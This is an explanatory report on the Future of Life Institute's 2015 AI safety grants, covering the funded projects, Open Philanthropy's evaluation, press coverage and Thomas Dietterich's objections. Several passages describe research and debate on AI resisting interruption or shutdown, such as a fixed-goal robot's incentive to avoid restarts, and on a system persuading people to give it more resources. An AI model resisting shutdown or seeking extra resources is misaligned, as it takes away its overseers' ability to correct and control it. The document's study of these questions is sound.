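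Michael Webb of Stanford proposed to work out the best path of taxes and subsidies as machines replace workers. Governments may have to tax the remaining earners more heavily to support everyone else. But higher taxes discourage effort, which technological progress depends on, so automation could slow further progress.

Seth Baum planned to estimate the risks of superintelligence with fault trees, which engineers use to trace how smaller events could combine to cause a disaster. For example, if a disaster requires three independent events with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, its probability is 1%. Baum would then estimate how much actions such as government safety rules would reduce the risk. The method makes assumptions explicit, but the accuracy of its results depends on the accuracy of the probabilities, and Baum acknowledged "deep uncertainty" about those.

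Nick Bostrom's center was less specific about what it would produce. Oxford University announced that computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts at Oxford and Cambridge would form a joint team to do technical and policy research. The university expected the grant to make Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute working on smarter-than-human AI.

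### Papers and workshops by the end of 2016

In its annual report for 2016, the Future of Life Institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by its grantees and 87 workshops that they had organized or attended. The papers included Russell's on the cooperative game and two other prominent results:

- *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, describes how to stop a learning system from taking human interruptions into account, so that it has no reason to avoid them. FLI credited it to Bostrom's grant, and Google DeepMind co-authored it.
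- A paper on "logical induction" from Fallenstein's project gives an algorithm for estimating how likely a logical statement is to be true before anyone has proved it.

FLI's list of papers has 42 items, not 43, and a few of them, including the paper on logical induction, are working papers or technical reports. FLI credits papers to 18 of the 37 grants, including six to Fallenstein's. Some of the other 19 grants were for teaching or events, and many had up to two years left, so the lack of papers doesn't mean they had failed. The grants paid for only 15 of the workshops. Russell's, Dietterich's and Evans's project pages all list the same series of meetings in Berkeley, so FLI may have counted some events more than once.

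Even exact counts couldn't show what the grants caused, because most winners were established researchers who would have published something anyway, and many papers had several funders. The US Navy's research office and DARPA supported Evans's co-authors on the 2015 paper, although FLI had wanted projects that DARPA was unlikely to fund. The Future of Humanity Institute credited both FLI and another donor, Alexander Tamas, with funding an online textbook by Evans's team. A conference had accepted the 2015 paper by that fall, within months of the grant's start, so the team may have begun it before the grant. Comparing the winners with finalists who narrowly lost would be more informative, but FLI kept the rejected applications confidential.

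### Open Philanthropy's verdict

Open Philanthropy tried to judge the research after a year and a half. It thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine others were promising enough that it might have funded them directly, and they probably wouldn't have happened without the competition. These 13 made up about a third of the 37 projects.

Open Philanthropy was less impressed with the six policy and strategy projects. It thought some of them might have gone ahead without the grants, and it probably wouldn't have wanted to fund any of them itself. If Bostrom's center was one of the six, these doubts applied to more than a fifth of the money. Open Philanthropy also thought that eight grantees in the effective altruism movement would have been somewhat likely to do similar work without the grants.

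The verdict came mainly from Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy. He had little confidence in his verdict because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. Open Philanthropy avoided naming most projects to protect their reputations, so outsiders can't check its judgments against the papers.

It reviewed the first-year reports of the eight projects that had been below the funding bar until it added its money. Six had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. This is mild evidence that the extra money wasn't wasted, though it relies on the grantees' own reports.

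Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers described their existing work as AI safety and carried on as before. FLI had warned applicants against this. Such cases are hard to identify because good research often extends earlier work. Platzer, for instance, openly proposed to build on a tool he already had. The important question is whether the money led researchers to work on safety problems they would otherwise have ignored, which a list of publications doesn't show.

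Some of the benefits may have been indirect. Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's in one of the National Science Foundation's (NSF) calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy understood that an NSF official had contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, but it wasn't sure whether the competition had also played a part. It thought a DARPA program on explainable AI might be related to the competition too, but had no specific evidence. It concluded that its own contribution had probably made little difference to these effects, since FLI would have run the competition without it.

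### Later work by the grantees

In the summer of 2016, Open Philanthropy gave Russell over $5.5 million, about 16 times his FLI award, for a new Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley.

Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. By December 2021 he had moved to the Alignment Research Center, according to an interview by Daniel Filan (2021), who had earlier helped write Evans's textbook.

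Another 2015 winner, Long Ouyang, proposed software that would write programs by working out what a user means from a few examples. Christiano's *Publications* lists two papers he and Ouyang co-wrote on training AI systems to summarize text with human feedback. Dario Amodei, who had sat on FLI's review panel, also co-wrote the first, from 2020. The second, from 2021, extended the work to whole books. Both appeared after the 2015 grants had ended, and nothing shows that the grants led to them.

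Dietterich was still working on unfamiliar objects in 2024, when he gave a conference talk he called a progress report. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich 2024) reviewed what researchers had learned since 2016 about detecting anomalies and near misses.

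## How the press reported the grants

Most news reports of the grants in July 2015 relied on FLI's press release, an interview that its president, Max Tegmark, gave to Bloomberg, or both. Malay Mail, a Malaysian newspaper, printed the Bloomberg report on 2 July. Tegmark described a race between the growing power of AI and people's growing wisdom in managing it. Until then, he said, all the investment had gone into making the systems more intelligent, and "this is the first time there's been an investment in the other".

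Tegmark's claim was an exaggeration. MIRI alone had revenue of over $1.2 million in 2014 for its work on the risks of advanced AI. GiveWell claimed more narrowly that these were the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject. Business Insider's *We now know how Elon Musk's $10 million donation will help* printed Tegmark's version without comment. Le Monde did too, according to a summary by the website Genethique (2015).

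### Headlines and articles

Bloomberg gave its story a sober headline, *Musk-Backed Group Probes Risks Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2015). TimesLIVE in South Africa ran a shortened version as *Musk sets out to slay demon* (2015), a reference to Musk's remark in October 2014 that "we are summoning the demon".

Other headlines took a similar tone. The Oxford Martin School, which housed Nick Bostrom's institute, ran a news report on its website titled *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Trusted Reviews published *Here's how Elon Musk is stopping AI from killing us all* (2015), and Entrepreneur published Shandrow's *Elon Musk's Money Is Being Used to Stop AI From Obliterating Humans*. The full headline of Android Authority's *$7 million in grants awarded to projects that will stop an AI* (2015) ended with "taking over the world", and the full headline of Business Insider's *These are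 the research projects Elon Musk is funding* ended with "turn out evil".

More restrained reports included Vanian's *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (2015) in Fortune, Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers*, BigDATAwire's *Elon Musk Donates $7M to Harness AI* (2015) and CBS Sacramento's *Elon Musk Gives $7 Million To Rein In Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The public radio program On Point spent 47 minutes on the subject on 16 July, in Ashbrook's *Managing The Artificial Intelligence Risk* (2015).

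The table compares eleven of these reports. Readers can still find them online, but they are not a representative sample of the coverage.

| Report | Threat in the headline | Open Philanthropy named? | Projects described | Grantee quoted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay Mail (Bloomberg) | None | Yes | Center, two others by title | No |
| Vanian (Fortune) | None | Yes | Legal liability, explanations | No |
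| Engadget | None | Yes | Center, preferences, explanations, weapons | No |
| BigDATAwire | None | Yes | Center, preferences, finance, weapons and others | Dietterich, from FLI's release |
| CBS Sacramento | None | Yes | Center, Berkeley | Dietterich, from FLI's release |
| Ashbrook (On Point) | None | No | Explanations | Veloso and Dietterich, as guests |
| Business Insider | AI turning out evil | Yes | Eight, including the center | No |
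| Oxford Martin School | Evil AI | Yes | Center, weapons, ethics | Bostrom |
| Android Authority | AI taking over the world | No | The eight in FLI's release | No |
| Trusted Reviews | AI killing us all | No | The eight in FLI's release | No |
| Shandrow (Entrepreneur) | AI obliterating humans | No | None | No |

None of the ten written reports quoted an outside critic, and On Point's guests were Tegmark and two grantees. Bostrom's quotation came at least partly from his grant application. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) attributes one of the quoted sentences to the application's technical abstract.

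The articles were often calmer than their headlines. Business Insider used "evil" in its headline but soberly described eight projects, including a code of ethics for AI and a study of what happens when machines do most of the work. The gap was widest at Electronic Specifier, which ran FLI's own release under the headline *Elon Musk saves mankind from evil AI*. But Shandrow's article was as alarming as its headline, warning that people might end up as pets or "exterminated like bugs".

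Vanian did the most to explain the research. He illustrated the question of legal liability by asking who should get the ticket if a robot runs a red light. To show why explanations matter, he imagined a stock-trading program that makes money partly through illegal trades. A person could ask the program to explain why it was making those trades and then stop it, although this would work only if the explanation were accurate.

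Vanian also interviewed Daniel Dewey, who oversaw the grants. Dewey said that much AI research, especially at big technology companies, aimed to improve performance. He compared the field to a nuclear power plant, where one engineer makes the reactor more efficient and another makes sure it doesn't blow up. Vanian introduced him as an FLI program officer and didn't mention that he was also a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, which shared the largest grant.

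### The Terminator comparison

*Terminator Genisys* opened the week of the announcement, and FLI mentioned the film in its release to dismiss it. Tegmark said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". He told Bloomberg the film was a great reminder of "what we should not worry about".

Reporters had already made the comparison in January, when Musk pledged his $10 million. Quartz's *Elon Musk is spending $10 million to save us* likened his fears to those of anyone raised on Terminator films, and Jalopnik published *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* the same week. In June, Tegmark noted in *CBS takes on AI* (Tegmark 2015) that a television segment had avoided the "tired old" message that robots will turn evil.

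Five of the eleven reports in the table included one of Tegmark's two remarks about the film, so the tactic got a correction into print. But three of those five had headlines about evil or deadly AI. The remark also gave reporters another reason to write about the film. The Kurzweil Library's *Future of Life Institute awards $7M to explore artificial intelligence risks* (2015) misstated it in a subheading as a prediction that the film itself would distract people. The article also reported, as "related news", that a robot had killed a technician at a Volkswagen plant. Volkswagen had said that the robot wasn't defective.

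FLI's larger difficulty was its main donor, Musk. A report from the week of the announcement, which the blog Tech News Tech Gadgets (2017) copied under a headline about "killer AI", called Tegmark's statement fair. It added that Musk had brought up Terminator himself when discussing his worries, and that he thought AI could be "more dangerous than nukes". FLI had put Musk's name in the first line of its release, which attracted attention to the grants but also made his more dramatic remarks an obvious part of the story.

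### Errors about the money and the research

The most common mistake was to credit Musk with all the funding. Vanian named Open Philanthropy as a partner but wrote that the $7 million was part of Musk's $10 million, when at most $6 million of it was. International Business Times also attributed the full $7 million to Musk and left out Open Philanthropy. TimesLIVE cut the end of Bloomberg's sentence, which had credited Open Philanthropy with $1.2 million. ZME Science (2015) reported that Musk gave $10 million to the 37 projects, over 40% more than FLI had announced.

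Several outlets got the funding right. Bloomberg and Business Insider named both donors and made clear that Musk had paid only part of the money. CNET wrote that the money came "partly" from Musk, and Cardoza copied that passage to a programmers' forum in *Elon Musk-backed group gives $7M to explore artificial intelligence risks*. Shandrow wrote of extermination but correctly put Musk's share at $6 million.

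CBS Sacramento reported that the largest individual grant had gone to Berkeley, but Bostrom's center received $1.5 million, over four times as much. The station credited its story to Datanami (now BigDATAwire), which had listed the center first and then called Berkeley's award the largest "individual" grant, apparently meaning the largest for a single project. CBS Sacramento repeated that phrase without mentioning the $1.5 million. It also wrote that the Berkeley team would observe how people interact with AI programs, but the team's project was about how AI systems could learn what people want.

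Two news outlets also misreported the role of four technology companies. FLI's release mentioned that research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and the founders of DeepMind, had signed its January letter. BigDATAwire listed the companies among those "backing the research effort", and CBS Sacramento repeated this in a story about who was paying for the grants. None of the four companies funded them.

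BigDATAwire and the report on the Oxford Martin School's website both counted the center as an addition to the 37 projects, although it was one of them. Inside Philanthropy's *$10 Million Isn't Much to Fight Humanity's "Biggest Existential Threat"* put the awards at about $36,000 to $340,000, which leaves out the center and the two smallest awards.

Mistakes about the research were fewer, but even otherwise reliable reports contained some. Engadget correctly reported the donors and the largest award but said some teams would teach AI what people prefer from their "body language". FLI had written "behavior", which in these projects meant people's choices and actions. Business Insider suggested that learning human preferences could make AI systems behave more like humans and less like "rational machines". Owain Evans's team at Oxford wanted AI to allow for human irrationality, rather than copy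 it, when working out what people want.

### Dietterich's objections

Thomas Dietterich had won $200,000 for a project on how AI systems can cope with the unfamiliar. He was also president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. In a statement to the blog Etopia News, he welcomed the grants on AAAI's behalf but objected to two ideas in CNET's article about them.

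The first was that AI is not yet as smart as people but soon will be. Dietterich replied that this treats intelligence as a single quantity, like temperature, when it has many dimensions. Computers were already better than people at complex calculation and at organizing the contents of the web, but much worse at many other things. He expected them to overtake people in many more ways, though perhaps not in all. Progress came from many separate innovations, he said, so no system would suddenly "wake up" and discover that it was intelligent.

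This is a good argument against stories of a sudden awakening, but a weaker one against the risk itself. An AI system could be dangerous without surpassing people at everything. Surpassing them at hacking and persuasion might be enough.

Dietterich also objected to the idea that growing capability would be the main reason people lose control of AI, because ordinary software bugs can have the same effect. In 2015 people could usually stop a faulty program by pressing control-C or restarting the computer. But he warned that protecting computers against attackers may also make them harder to shut down when something goes wrong.

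Dietterich was right that losing control doesn't require advanced AI. But a program with a bug usually has no incentive to resist a restart, whereas the fixed-goal robot that Stuart Russell's team studied did. An off-switch that works on the buggy program may therefore fail on the robot. Dietterich accepted that capability could be the cause in some scenarios, and that some of FLI's money would go to studying them. He disagreed about which cause would matter most, and gave no estimate for either.

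CNET may also have deserved less blame than he gave it. *Elon Musk Donates Millions to Protect Humans from Artificial Intelligence* (Crowe, 2015) quoted CNET's explanation that many of the winners simply wanted to understand AI and its effects. CNET gave Duke's study of ethics and Rice's work on the future of jobs as examples.

Dietterich set out his own view of the extreme case in an essay that year, *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (Dietterich 2015). He argued that a runaway growth in AI's abilities would require a system to repeat four steps:

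1. It experiments on the world.
2. It discovers shortcuts that make hard computing problems manageable.
3. It uses them to design new computers and algorithms.
4. It gives these creations the autonomy and resources to do the same.

He thought only the fourth step was dangerous, and he knew of no system that had taken it. He therefore argued that people should limit the resources such a system can give to what it designs. He considered this easy because engineers do it whenever they test a new device. He dismissed as science fiction the worry that a devious system might talk people into giving it more. He also thought rules on the third step would be difficult to enforce, but he didn't explain why a developer who ignored those rules would obey limits on the fourth.

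Dietterich was just as firm on the radio show *On Point*. According to Oregon State University's *EECS's Tom Dietterich at the Forefront of AI Dialog* (2015), a caller wanted robots programmed to love, and the host, Tom Ashbrook, asked what would happen if AI one day ran the world without recognizing love. "We will not let AI run the world," Dietterich replied. His reply stated an intention but didn't explain how people would keep to it.

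### Critics of the program

No named critic of the July awards is known. Inside Philanthropy mentioned that some people, whom it didn't identify, considered fears of AI "off-base". The publication itself complained that $10 million was very little to spend on what Musk called humanity's biggest existential threat.

The most direct criticism came from anonymous readers of Trusted Reviews. One wondered why Musk would respond to the dangers of AI research by paying for more of it, and supposed that people building AI weapons had already thought about how to control them. Another pointed out that some of the topics had nothing to do with "future robotic overlords". FLI had intended this, since its rules allowed work on present-day problems. A third replied that control had probably never been the main focus of earlier research. Dewey made a similar argument in Fortune.

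We Need More Science's *Google and Elon Musk to Decide What Is Good for Humanity* (2015) was a harsher attack, published in January, before FLI had chosen any projects. It criticized the research priorities that later became the basis of the competition, and predicted a modern version of the Salem witch trials in which technologies that competed with AI would be the victims. The 37 awards give little support to this prediction, because they paid for research and gave FLI no power over anyone else's technology.

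### Publicity by FLI, the funders and the winners

FLI prepared for the announcement without a public relations professional. Two days before the announcement, it held a media dinner in San Francisco. Speakers included Tallinn and Russell, who was about to receive the largest project grant. Conn (2015) mentioned the dinner but not which journalists attended.

The winners' announcements were mostly plain. Oxford University named only Musk in its headline but credited both Musk and Open Philanthropy in the text. It quoted Bostrom, who mentioned only Musk and said he had "characteristically" decided to do something about AI. Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) left Musk out of the headline, and the Cambridge center used the same wording two weeks later. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thanked FLI and named both donors. So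 these winners weren't to blame when some news reports omitted Open Philanthropy, and neither was FLI's release, which named it in the first sentence.

It isn't clear how many articles covered the awards. The Future of Life Institute counted over 1,000 articles about itself and its members in 2015, but that total included coverage of its open letters and Musk's pledge. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) listed 1,821 articles about the July letter on autonomous weapons alone, so the two organizations must have counted differently. The On Point broadcast was the only item in Conn's selection of the year's coverage that was specifically about the new research program.

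Open Philanthropy was pleased with the publicity overall, although it thought handling it without a professional was a risk. The misunderstanding over the press release arose because Open Philanthropy hadn't understood FLI's timetable and hadn't told FLI that it expected more time for its review. It decided to agree on such plans earlier in future. It also saw some risk that more attention to AI would lead governments to introduce counterproductive regulation, but expected the grants, on balance, to make such regulation less likely.
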